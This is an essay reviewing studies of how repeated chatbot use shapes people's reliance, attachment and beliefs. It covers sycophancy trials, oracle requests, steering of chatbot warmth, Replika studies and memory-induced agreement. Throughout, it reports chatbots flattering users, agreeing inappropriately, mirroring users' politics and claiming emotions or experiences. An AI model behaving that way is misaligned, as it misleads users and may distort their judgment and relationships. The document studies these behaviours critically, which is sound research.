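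A steady difference and a growing one can have the same average. The weekly figures in the table below are invented, and chosen to average 0.37 points, the difference the trial found.

| Difference between groups | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Widening | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| Fading | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

These patterns imply very different effects over a year of use. If the difference is stable, the year will look much like the first week. If it widens, three weeks cover only the start of the effect. If it fades, most of the harm happens before anyone starts to worry.

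To tell them apart, researchers can fit an equation such as

outcome = a + b × S + c × t + g × (S × t)

where S is 1 for someone with the sycophantic chatbot and 0 for someone with the neutral one, and t is the number of weeks since the first weekly survey. The neutral group changes by c each week, and the sycophantic group by c + g. The difference between them is therefore b + g × t. A lasting gap has a b different from zero and a g of zero. A widening gap has a g that makes the difference larger each week. The term containing g is a condition-by-time interaction, and only a test of g can show that the effect of sycophancy grew.

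A rising line in the sycophantic group is not enough to show an effect of sycophancy, because c may be rising for everyone. People get used to a chatbot, learn what to ask it and run out of easy topics whichever version they have. *Are differences between groups different at different occasions?* (Leppink, O'Sullivan and Winston, 2017) points out that in most medical education studies that test groups repeatedly, researchers are more interested in how the groups differ over time than in the average difference.

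Ibrahim and colleagues included this interaction in their models, but they report no estimate or test of it for advice-seeking in the main text. The weekly question also has no comparable baseline, because people answered it about "an AI chatbot" in general before the trial and about their assigned chatbot during it. The first comparable answer came after a week, when most people had already had four conversations. The full shift could have appeared after just one conversation, in which case a single-session experiment with the same question would have found it.

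The accumulation model from earlier gives a rough idea of what growth would have looked like. If people retained 95% of the effect from one conversation to the next, the difference after twelve conversations would be about 2.5 times the difference after four. If they retained half, the difference would reach 94% of its maximum after four conversations and then look flat. The early, steady shift therefore fits low retention, but it fits equally well with people deciding on the first day that the chatbot is a good listener and never changing their minds. These explanations differ in what should happen when someone stops using the chatbot, but the trial's last measurements came as the conversations ended.

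The trial could also have missed moderate growth in the difference between groups. With roughly 340 people per group, and assuming that people's answers in the first and last weeks correlate at 0.7, it had an 80% chance of detecting growth of about 0.17 SD, which is nearly as large as the average difference of 0.19 SD.

Feeling understood by the chatbot comes closer to a cumulative effect. This feeling grew over the three weeks in both the sycophantic and the neutral group, although neither chatbot remembered earlier conversations. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, it started higher and rose more steeply in the sycophantic group. A single session would have shown only the higher starting point. The other measures taken after each session stayed flat or fell slightly.

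But the main text includes no test of whether the two slopes differ. The models let people start at different levels but treated everyone in a group as changing at the same rate. The researchers had planned to let these rates vary and to use the simpler model only if the calculation failed. If people actually change at different rates, the simpler model tends to make a difference in slopes look more certain than it is. The steeper rise is therefore a reasonable hypothesis to test in a longer trial, but it is not yet established.

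### A trend that was significant on its own

In *LLMs as Oracles*, a later analysis of the same trial, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) did run the direct test, but on a different outcome. They searched participants' messages for ones that treat a chatbot as an oracle by asking it to settle a personal question with no single correct answer, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" Asking what might make such criticism fair does not count, because the user still has to decide whether it was fair.

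A language model sorted 95,405 messages from 1,015 participants under nine labels. On a separate test sample, its labels matched those of each of two human annotators a little over 70% of the time.

| Chatbot | Share of messages that were oracle requests | Correlation with session number | p for that group's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 5.4% | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| Challenging | 5.5% | 0.55 | 0.06 |
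| Neutral | 4.4% | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The overall difference between the groups was significant. Each person sent about 94 messages, so the difference amounts to roughly one additional oracle request per person over three weeks. The challenging chatbot had the same effect as the sycophantic one, which suggests that agreement was not the cause. Both chatbots took a position on the user's problem, and people may ask for more verdicts when a chatbot gives them.

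The estimated trends in oracle requests were almost identical in the sycophantic and neutral groups, and a direct test found no significant difference between them (p = 0.990). The right-hand columns show a significant increase only in the sycophantic group, but this is not evidence that sycophancy made people increasingly dependent on the chatbot's judgment.

This happens because "not significant" does not mean "zero". Requests tended to rise in all three groups, but the rise was consistent enough to pass the conventional threshold only in the sycophantic group and was slightly too variable in the others. Gelman and Stern (2006) described this problem in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

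*It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (Gelman, 2019) shows that the problem also affects results that are not close to the threshold. Suppose two identical experiments give p = 0.005 and p = 0.2. Most researchers would call the first strong evidence and ignore the second. The estimates are 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero (a standard error is the typical size of the error due to chance), so they are about 1.5 standard errors apart. But both estimates are uncertain, so the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large, and the gap is only about 1.1 times that standard error. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that big more than a quarter of the time.

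The trial's p-values imply that each correlation was calculated from twelve points, one average per session. After Fisher's transformation, the usual conversion for comparing correlations, 0.62 and 0.40 differ by 0.30, with a standard error of 0.47. Two groups with the same underlying correlation would differ by at least that much about half the time. Also, a correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is, so two groups can have the same slope and different correlations.

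Comparison with the other groups makes it more likely that oracle requests rose because of something all participants shared, such as growing familiarity with the chatbot or the task. If the trial had included only the sycophantic group, the researchers would have seen a rise in that group's requests (p = 0.03) and might well have blamed flattery.

The result covers one behaviour and does not show that the preference for the chatbot's advice, or the feeling of being understood, also grew at equal rates. Three weeks may also be too short. *LLMs as Oracles* also reports on 52 regular users who donated their chat histories, some going back to 2022. Among their messages on personal questions, the odds that a message was an oracle request rose by about 40% a year within the same person. At that pace, the odds would rise by about 2% in three weeks, far too little to detect in the trial.

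The donated histories have no control group, and the chatbots changed a great deal over those years. Oracle requests increased in number as people used chatbots more, and they became a larger share of personal questions, but their share of everything these users typed did not rise detectably.

### Whether flattery makes people blame others

One possible explanation for the drop in social satisfaction is that people think worse of those they quarrel with when a chatbot keeps telling them they are right. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this in an additional experiment in which 1,099 people each had one conversation about a conflict. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the sycophantic one did not detectably increase the blame they put on the other person or reduce their willingness to take that person's perspective.

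Part of the effect that Cheng and colleagues found in their experiments on quarrels, which had no neutral group, may therefore have come from the disapproving chatbot. The trial's results are consistent with this, since after their sessions people with the sycophantic chatbot felt more certain of their views than people with the challenging one, but not significantly more than people with the neutral one. The outcomes do not match exactly, though, because someone can feel less need to apologise after a quarrel without blaming the other person more.

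The additional experiment is weaker as an explanation of the trial's result, because it used a single conversation to rule out a cause of an effect observed over twelve conversations. With about 550 people per group, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.17 SD. A smaller increase in blame could have gone undetected and then added up over several quarrels with the same person. Adding the blame questions to the weekly survey would have been a better test.

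### Why people felt less satisfied

Ibrahim and colleagues prefer the explanation that the chatbot raised the standard by which people judge their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group, the gap was 0.13 points. Using mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, the researchers attributed 41% of the drop in satisfaction to this narrower gap.

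A mediation analysis multiplies two quantities. The first is the chatbot's effect on the intermediate step, here the gap, and random assignment supports this part. The second is the relation between the gap and satisfaction among people with the same chatbot, whose differences in the gap were not randomly assigned. A woman who has just fallen out with her best friend will feel less understood by people and less satisfied with her social life, whichever chatbot she has. The gap also partly reflects how understood people feel by others, which is close to what the satisfaction question measures, so the two are almost guaranteed to be related.

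The researchers add that the remaining effect of sycophancy on satisfaction was no longer significant once they controlled for the gap (p = 0.13). This result can mislead in a similar but milder way. If the gap accounts for 41% of the effect, 59% remains, and the analysis has not shown that this larger part is zero.

They also used mediation analysis to explain the shift in advice-seeking. Feeling understood by the chatbot accounted for 59% of it, the helpfulness of the conversations for 48%, and better mood for 34%. These add up to 141%, so they can't be separate portions of the effect. People who feel understood by a chatbot also tend to find it helpful and to feel better afterwards, and the analysis can't show which of these matters. To find out, researchers would have to vary them separately, for instance with a chatbot that shows understanding but doesn't agree.

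### Whether people would choose it

People in the trial were each assigned a chatbot. In a separate study, 500 people had three-turn conversations with each of the three versions, unlabelled and in random order, and said which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected if people had no preference. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

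Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference when the alternative was an ordinary chatbot. In the three-week study, the neutral version lacked even the validation that chatbots usually give, so many people may have chosen the chatbot that felt most like the ones they knew.

A choice made after three turns is also weak evidence of what people would do after three weeks. The trial could have let participants switch at the end, when some might have tired of constant agreement, but it did not. Participants earned a $10 bonus for completing all twelve sessions, on top of hourly pay, so their return visits are not evidence that they wanted to come back.

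### How close the trial came to ordinary use

The choice of topics probably made the effects larger than they would be in daily life. The researchers wrote all 16 prompts around questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep, because uncritical support could do the most harm there. This is a sensible way to look for an effect, but it exposes participants to uncritical support almost as often as possible. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets would receive it far less often.

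Ordinary chatbots fall somewhere between the trial's sycophantic and neutral versions, so a company that made its chatbot somewhat less flattering should expect a smaller change than the one measured in the trial.

Other features of the trial may have made the effects smaller. The chatbots remembered nothing between sessions, and Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that a stored profile of the user increased agreement considerably in some models. GPT-4o was also well behind the leading models when the trial ran, from January to April 2026. People might rely more on a newer model if it gave better advice, or its flattery might be subtler and harder to notice.

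Nearly all the outcomes are also self-reported. Nobody observed whether participants took their next problem to the chatbot or to a friend, or counted the hours they spent with other people. The comparison between groups is still fair if everyone misremembers to the same degree, but a chatbot that makes people feel good about themselves could also affect how they describe their week. People do misreport their own chatbot use. In *LLMs as Oracles*, 52 users donated their chat histories and said what they mostly used a chatbot for on personal questions. Only 12 correctly named their most frequent type of request. The users tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and to underestimate how often they asked the chatbot to decide for them.

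## One conversation compared with a month of conversations

To find out what repetition adds, researchers need to give some people one conversation and others many, with the same chatbot and the same questions. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two randomized trials that came close to this design, run in the UK between April and June 2025. In one, people talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, participants used it on a single day and answered a follow-up survey about a month later.

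| | Month of conversations | One conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who entered | 2,028 | 1,506 |
| Sessions | Up to 20 | One |
| Final survey | On the last day of use | About a month after the session |
| People who finished | 1,820 (91% of those who started talking) | 1,303 (87%) |

Within each trial, the researchers randomly assigned how warm the chatbot was, whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics, and whether the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. They recruited for both trials from the same pool but did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other, so people who signed up for twenty sessions may have differed from those who signed up for one.

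### How the researchers set the chatbot's warmth

Kirk and colleagues studied what they call relationship-seeking behaviour, in which a chatbot jokes, shows a personality, simulates emotion, claims to have lived through things and acts as if it cares about the user. If a woman mentions a bad day at work, a relationship-seeking chatbot might reply that it knows the feeling and has been wondering how she was. A relationship-avoiding chatbot might list ways to raise the problem with her manager.

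The obvious way to produce such differences is to write instructions for the model, but the researchers changed its internal calculations instead. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers, which pass through many layers before the model produces its next word. The researchers took thousands of pairs of replies, each with one relationship-seeking and one relationship-avoiding version. From these they calculated a single list of numbers, called a steering vector, which they could add at one layer:

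new internal numbers = original internal numbers + λ × steering vector

A positive λ makes relationship-seeking replies more likely, a negative λ makes them less likely, and 0 leaves the model unchanged. The trials used five settings from −1 to +1. This method requires access to a model's internals, so the researchers used Llama-3.1-70B, an open model much smaller than the leading systems.

Steering is especially useful in a long trial, because participants have twenty chances to ask the chatbot to behave differently. In one test, simulated users asked the models to be less friendly. Relationship-seeking fell by about four points on a ten-point scale in models that had only written instructions, but moved by less than a quarter of a point in strongly steered models. The main comparisons are between the two positive settings (the "warm" chatbots below) and the two negative ones (the "cold"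 chatbots). They exclude the unsteered model because it changed as easily as the instructed ones.

Warmth is different from sycophancy. A warm chatbot could sympathise with the man who missed his sister's birthday dinner and still tell him to apologise. But in this model the two increased together. Its score on a standard sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5, a slightly wider range of λ than participants encountered. People with a warm chatbot therefore probably received more agreement, and the trials can't separate the effects of warmth and agreement.

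People liked the moderate setting, 0.5, more than any other, including the warmest. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the median 2025 model corresponded to a setting of about 0.27, which was already fairly close to the one people liked best.

### Liking and wanting

Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure a person gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out or continue it. People mostly want what they like, but someone with an addiction can crave a drug that no longer gives them much pleasure. A milder case is a person who keeps opening an app that has begun to bore them.

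Kirk and colleagues measured liking by asking people after every conversation how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. Their main measure of wanting was how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. All ratings ran from 0 to 100.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session, the advantage was 4 points. Habituation to warmth explains only about half of this change. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points between the first session and the twentieth. Over the same period, people came to appreciate the cold chatbots, which had seemed dull at first, and their ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points overall.

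Kirk and colleagues conclude that first impressions overstate how much people will like a warm chatbot later, which matters because companies train models on ratings of brief exchanges. But people still liked the warm chatbots more after a month, though by a smaller margin, so a company choosing between the two in week four would have made the same choice as it would have on first impressions. If both trends continued in a straight line, the advantage would disappear after about twelve more sessions, though trends like these often level off.

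A single session would have been more misleading about conversation topics. Personal conversations were 2.7 points more engaging than political ones in the first session, but the average difference over the month was only 0.55 points, which could be due to chance. For the average to be that low, later personal conversations must have been slightly less engaging than later political ones. People also found personal conversations 4.34 points less helpful than political ones over the month. Warmth made no detectable difference to helpfulness at any stage.

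The weekly surveys asked about the relationship with the chatbot.

| Weekly measure | Warm minus cold, average over the month | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness that the conversations were over | +6.04 points | Rose 1.92 points a week, faster with warmer chatbots |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 points | Fell 1.70 points a week, faster with warmer chatbots |

People felt less understood as the weeks went by but were sorrier to stop, which supports the idea that liking and wanting diverged. However, the differences in how fast these feelings changed were modest. The published figures imply that the warm chatbots' lead on feeling understood shrank by only about 2 points between the first and last surveys, so most of it remained.

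The decline in feeling understood conflicts with the three-week sycophancy trial, where that feeling grew regardless of which chatbot people used. The trials used different models, and participants in the sycophancy trial reported the feeling after every session instead of once a week. Half of Kirk and colleagues' participants debated politics with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to argue for the proposal under discussion, which may not make people feel understood. It is hard to say which direction is typical without a trial that varies these features.

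Reliance depended more on the topic than on the chatbot's warmth. The researchers measured reliance by combining two questions, whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems between sessions and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. After one week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.21 points higher than those who discussed politics. After four weeks, the gap was 10.06 points. The corresponding gap in willingness to share personal thoughts grew from 4.15 to 9.26 points.

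A study that stopped after a week would have underestimated both gaps. Part of the reliance gap comes from the question, though, because it is easier to act on advice about sleep than on an argument about health service reform. That helps explain the initial gap but not why it widened. It could have widened because people discussing personal topics came to rely on the chatbot more or because those discussing politics came to rely on it less.

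### Sadness in the final week

The main evidence that wanting grew is a rise in sadness, which came mostly in the last week. The survey asked people whether they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". On the first three Fridays, "finished" meant until Monday, but on the fourth it meant for good. Because the same statement described a different situation in week four, a higher score that week does not show that attachment had been building since week one.

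The final week may instead have revealed an attachment that was already there. People often don't notice how much they value something until they are about to lose it, so the researchers might have recorded just as much sadness if they had ended access after the first week. Some of the sadness could also have been about the end of a daily routine, regular payments, and a study that 93% of participants said they had enjoyed.

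None of these explanations accounts by itself for the steeper rise with warmer chatbots, since everyone lost access on the same schedule. That difference is better evidence of an effect of warmth, although it is less certain (p = 0.027). It could still have appeared all at once, rather than building up with use, if people find the prospect of losing a warm chatbot sadder than that of losing a cold one. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to lose access after one, two or four weeks and asking everyone the same question on their last day. If attachment grows with use, the people who stop later should be sadder.

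The same doubt applies to the researchers' estimate of how many people wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. They sorted participants by whether each measure rose or fell over the month:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.4% as showing signals of forming a dependency. The figure means little on its own, because about a quarter of people would have fallen into each category even if nobody's feelings had changed and their answers had just varied a little each time. The study also measured wanting with only four answers per person, the last given on the day access ended.

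The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative, because noise and the final week affect all of them. For every 20 people given a warm chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed the pattern of rising wanting and falling liking. For every 12 people given personal conversations with a warm chatbot instead of political conversations with a cold one, one more person showed it. These differences are small but meaningful, though the outcome is a pair of trends in ratings and not a clinical diagnosis.

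### What a single conversation did not do

Five outcomes allow a direct comparison between one conversation and a month of them.

| Outcome | After a month of conversations | After one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who chose to say goodbye to the chatbot | 43.9% | 28.0% |
| Effect of warmth on the wish for AI companionship | +5.83 points | +0.63 points (p = 0.476) |
| Effect of personal topics on the wish for AI companionship | +7.37 points | +2.76 points (p = 0.146) |
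| Effect of warmth on belief that AI is conscious | +4.93 points | +0.63 points (p = 0.569) |
| Effect of warmth on emotional health | −0.02 SD (p = 0.645) | None detected |
| Effect of warmth on social health | +0.05 SD (p = 0.564) | None detected |
| Effect of personal topics on emotional health | −0.09 SD (p = 0.037) | None detected |

Saying goodbye is the only one of these measures that records what people did. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either leave or have a last conversation. Pay was the same either way, so those who stayed gave up time for no extra money. The share of people who said goodbye rose by a little more than half after a month. Kirk and colleagues write that people were twice as likely to do so, but that figure is the change in the odds.

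This comparison avoids the problem with the sadness question, because everyone was about to lose access. But it is only fair if the people in the two trials were alike. People who volunteer for a month of daily conversations and stay to the end may be the kind who would say goodbye to a chatbot anyway.

The effect of warmth on goodbyes is less clear. Average rates were similar for warm and cold chatbots (p = 0.389), partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. The researchers suspect these people were curious about how it would respond. Of those who said goodbye to it, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions. In a more detailed analysis, goodbyes varied with the warmth setting after a month but not after one conversation.

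For the wish for companionship and beliefs about consciousness, the table compares effects of warmth instead of overall levels. Each effect comes from random assignment within a trial, so it doesn't matter much if one trial attracted friendlier people. A large effect in one trial and an undetectable one in the other could still differ by chance, as the analysis of oracle requests showed. But the two effects of warmth on the wish for companionship probably do differ, since a rough calculation from the published figures puts them more than two standard errors apart. For personal topics the gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so a single personal conversation may well have had some lasting effect too.

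The timing is a more serious problem. People in the month-long trial answered these questions on the day of their last conversation, while people in the other trial answered about a month after their only one. The groups therefore differed in how recently they had talked to the chatbot as well as how often. Suppose a single warm conversation raises the wish for companionship by 5 points and the effect disappears within a week. The results would match those in the table even though repetition had added nothing except a more recent conversation. In the accumulation model's terms, the trials can't distinguish a small first effect that builds up from a larger one with low retention. A survey of the month-long group four weeks after it stopped would have helped a great deal.

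Kirk and colleagues found that, over the month, warmth in a chatbot raised participants' ratings of how conscious AI systems seem by 11.01 points and their belief that AI systems really are conscious by 4.93 points, though most remained sceptical. The researchers suggest that people generalised from one chatbot to AI as a whole. But the warm chatbots also simulated emotions and claimed experiences of their own, and some participants may have come to believe these claims a little more after hearing them for a month. Testing a friendly chatbot that never made such claims would show whether warmth alone has this effect.

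People seem to have quickly formed a view of the chatbot as a friend or a tool. Warmth moved that view 14.48 points towards "friend", one of the largest effects in the study, and the effect did not change detectably between the first weekly survey and the last. The first survey came after five conversations, so one conversation might have been enough to produce it.

### No benefit to health from a warmer chatbot

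The researchers combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After a month, people who had used warm and cold chatbots had similar scores. The 95% interval for the difference in emotional health ran from −0.10 to 0.06 SD, so any benefit from warmth was probably small. Warm chatbots did improve people's mood immediately after a conversation, by 2.89 points on average, but this effect shrank over the month. A single-session study of mood would therefore have found a benefit that did not extend to people's emotional and social health a month later.

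These comparisons are between kinds of chatbot. Everybody in the trial talked to one, so the results provide little evidence on whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one.

Kirk and colleagues compared the month-long trial with the single-conversation trial. People who had debated politics for a month had slightly better emotional health than people who had done so once, but people who had discussed personal problems for a month were no better or worse off than people who had discussed them once. The researchers infer that personal conversations deprived people of a chance to feel better but did not harm them directly.

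That inference depends on the comparison without random assignment. Taking part in a month-long study may have done everyone some good by providing a routine, some extra money and something to think about. If so, personal conversations could have done enough harm to cancel the benefit, and the scores would look the same. Each week the researchers also sent health service information to people who discussed personal matters and news coverage to those who discussed politics. This was a sensible way to protect participants, but it means the two groups differed in more than their conversations. The 0.09 SD difference between topics does rest on random assignment. It was absent after one conversation, and it is small enough that it should be confirmed before anyone relies heavily on it.

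### Novelty and what happens after it wears off

Before ChatGPT was released, research had found that a chatbot's appeal fades. Croes and Antheunis (2021) asked 118 people to get to know Mitsuku, a prize-winning social chatbot, in seven five-minute conversations over three weeks. Guingrich and Graziano (2025) recount in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that participants felt less drawn to Mitsuku and told it less about themselves as the study went on. A study of only the first conversation would have missed this decline. At the end, participants did not consider Mitsuku a friend.

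It isn't clear whether this was habituation or whether people were discovering the chatbot's faults. In van Zundert's *Interview on chatbots* (2019), the two researchers explain that Mitsuku began to repeat itself and barely recalled earlier conversations. The difference matters for predicting how people will respond to newer models, because better engineering can remove repetition but may not stop people getting used to a chatbot's voice. Habituation usually recedes after a break, so researchers could check whether ratings recover after one. Kirk and colleagues' participants had a short break every weekend, so higher ratings on Mondays than on the preceding Fridays would point to habituation.

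Croes and Antheunis also had no comparison group, and most of their participants were students. Boredom with filling in the same questionnaire seven times could explain some of the decline.

Other research found relationships that grew. For *A longitudinal study of human–chatbot relationships*, Skjuve and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 users of Replika, a companion chatbot, over 12 weeks. Their relationships with it formed gradually, with a lot of variation between people. These participants had chosen Replika themselves and were already using it when the study began, so the sample left out people who had tried it and quickly lost interest. Participants in the Mitsuku study had not chosen their chatbot, so both findings could be correct for the people studied.

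The same difficulty affects what Kirk and colleagues found about experienced users. Heavy users were sadder when conversations ended than people who had rarely or never used AI, by 11.4 points, and keener on AI companionship in future, by 19.9 points. This is the opposite of what one would expect if attachment came mainly from novelty, but people who take to chatbots easily are more likely to become heavy users. The researchers also did not find that heavy users responded more strongly than others to the combination of warmth and personal topics.

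Guingrich and Graziano's own trial avoids this selection by randomly assigning people either to chat with Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play *New York Times* word games. They recruited 183 people and had them do their assigned activity for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. Participants did so on 6.6 days a week on average, and 155 completed the study.

The researchers found no overall difference in loneliness, social health or the effect people thought the activity had on their relationships. But the trial was small. With 78 people in one group and 77 in the other, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 SD, which is several times larger than most effects in this field. Its null results therefore rule out only a dramatic effect of three weeks with Replika.

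The groups did differ for a while on one outcome, which was how much people wanted support, company or someone to talk to at that moment, rated from 1 to 5. The Replika group scored higher on day 7 (1.95 against 1.46) and day 14 (1.94 against 1.49), but not on day 21. A study with surveys only at the start and end would have missed this difference, and a two-week study would have reported it as a lasting change. The difference may also have been partly due to chance, because the researchers made 18 comparisons across five measures and several time points, and about one of those should pass the usual threshold by chance.

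Four weeks after the trial, Guingrich and Graziano asked 130 of the participants whether they had kept going without being paid. In the word-game group, 40 of 65 had continued for at least a few days, and 26 were still playing. In the Replika group, 14 of 65 had continued for at least a few days, and 6 were still using it. Continuing without pay is closer to a measure of wanting than sadness on a Friday is, and these results suggest that three weeks of daily use leaves most people with little urge to continue. Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increases the wish for AI companionship, but the average rise was 6 points on a 100-point scale, which could still leave most people uninterested.

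The word games were a demanding comparison because they offer a new puzzle every day and many people play them out of habit. Replika could be less habit-forming than Wordle and still keep a minority of its users. Six people are too few to show who those users might be, and people who seek out a companion chatbot may be much more likely to be among them than people assigned one by a researcher.

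## Chatbots that remember their users

The chatbots in the three-week sycophancy trial did not retain earlier conversations, so they could not adapt to participants over the course of the study. Many commercial chatbots save notes about their users. If the man who skipped his sister's birthday dinner has used one for a year, it may have a note that he hates lateness and is learning to set boundaries, which could make it more likely to tell him he was right. A note that this is his third family quarrel since spring could have the opposite effect. Either way, a researcher who types his question into a new session without those notes won't see the reply he gets.

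A language model writes each reply from the text it receives, called its context. A company can add a user's earlier messages to that context, or have a model condense them into a short profile and add the profile instead. As the history grows, the context changes, so the answers may change even if the underlying model stays the same. *PersistBench* (2026) defines memory-induced sycophancy as a failure in which a user's stored beliefs or traits sway an answer that shouldn't depend on them. For example, an explanation of a tax law might vary with the user's political party.

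Companies also change the model itself. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw the update three days later. People keeping a diary of their chatbot use that week could have recorded the chatbot agreeing with them more, for reasons unrelated to how long they had used it. OpenAI adds that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that the company had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

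Replies can also change within one conversation. *FIGS* (2026) tested models in conversations with five user turns and found only 6% of the sycophantic failures in the first reply, compared with the 20% expected if failures were spread evenly. The scoring may explain part of this gap, because the judge quoted the clearest failure in each conversation, and models often restated a biased judgment more strongly as the user pushed.

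### Real conversations as test material

The most direct evidence about ordinary use comes from Jain and colleagues at MIT and Penn State, who asked US students to bring their everyday questions to a study chatbot for two weeks and analysed data from 38 of them. The chatbot, GPT-4.1 Mini, kept everything in a single continuous conversation. Students sent 90 messages on average, mostly about practical matters such as writing, coursework, money and food. Only six had conversations that the topic analysis labelled as emotional well-being.

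The researchers then used these conversations to test five models. They took ten disputes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole in which voters had blamed the poster, and rewrote them as short questions ending in some version of "Was I wrong?" In one, a traveller with a visa goes to a hotel and leaves a friend who has no visa in the airport for 17 hours. Each model answered with no history, with unrelated text as long as a student's conversation, with the student's real conversation, or with a profile of up to 20 sentences drawn from that conversation. A reply counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

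| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with unrelated text | Change with the student's conversation | Change with a profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1* | +2* | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | −6* |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | −9 | +5* | +3* |

Changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that could easily be due to chance. In four of the five models, agreement rose with at least one kind of personal history. The profile had the largest effect in three of them. Because of how the researchers set up their regression, the figures for conversations and profiles strictly apply only to students who were neither men nor liberals. Averaged over the whole sample, the rise for Gemini with a profile is about 42 points. In the accumulation model, the long-run effect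 is proportional to the exposure rate, so raising that rate from 30% to 72% would multiply the effect by 2.4. Ordinary use would produce a smaller change, since most questions are not about quarrels in which the user was at fault.

Models that received the profile were also told to base their answers on the user's personality traits, while models that received the raw conversation were given no such instruction. The 45 points therefore combine the effect of having information about the user with the effect of being told to use it. Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may matter more. In the two models they checked, agreement did not depend on how accurately the model had understood the student's personality, which fits that suspicion. Giving each model another student's profile with the same instructions would have been a good test.

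Conversation length may also make models more agreeable. GPT-4.1 Mini became as agreeable after unrelated text as after the student's own conversation. In MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Jain says that length may sometimes matter more than content. The Llama results are weak evidence for this, because long contexts often made the model produce gibberish, and the researchers had to discard 55% of its unrelated texts and 38% of its real conversations. The GPT-5.1 results are evidence against length as the cause. Personal history seemed to have no effect on GPT-5.1 when compared with no history, but unrelated text made the model less agreeable. Compared with text of the same length, the students' conversations left it about 11 points more agreeable on average.

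Penn State's headline, *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report*, suggests a trend that the researchers did not measure. They tested each model with the whole two weeks of history or with none. They could use the data they already have to find out whether agreement grows steadily or jumps after the first few messages, by giving the models only the first day of each conversation, then the first three days, and so on.

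### When models mirrored political views

The political test had a different result. Jain and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini to explain one policy on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Each student saw two answers per topic, one written with their conversation as context and one without. They rated from 1 to 4 how closely each answer matched their own views, not knowing which was which.

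On average, the conversation made no detectable difference. Answers moved towards a student's views only when the model could work out what those views were. The researchers had each model guess the student's politics, then asked the student how accurate the guess was. The conversation moved answers towards the views of students who called the guess very accurate by about 0.4 points more with Claude, and 0.25 points more with GPT-4.1 Mini, than it did for students whose politics the model declined to guess.

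This link is less certain than the result on quarrels. Students whose views were easy to guess may have held opinions that the models tend to express anyway, and the regression didn't adjust for how those students rated the answers written without their history. Still, the change in rating from the answer without history to the answer with it tended to be more favourable when the guess was better, so there is probably some real mirroring.

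The study shows that regular users may encounter a more agreeable chatbot than people in a single-session experiment do, but its results do not show whether this changes the users. The researchers did not test whether the students became more sure of themselves or shifted their politics, and they list both as questions for later work.

### Profiles in newer models

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They wrote 3,298 messages for invented users and counted agreement only where the user's claim called for correction or resistance. This measure avoids the weakness, described earlier, of using only Reddit quarrels in which voters had blamed the writer.

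| Text placed before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| One-paragraph profile of that user | +7.0 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long personal conversation, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| Profile of a different user | Little change |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

The profile raised inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Length alone slightly reduced it, so Jain's suggestion about length may hold only for certain models. A profile of the wrong person had little effect, which suggests that a profile's content matters as well as its presence. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote each message to suit one invented user, so another person's profile would often have been irrelevant. They say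 the test measures how sensitive models are to a profile, and caution that it doesn't estimate how often real users meet the problem.

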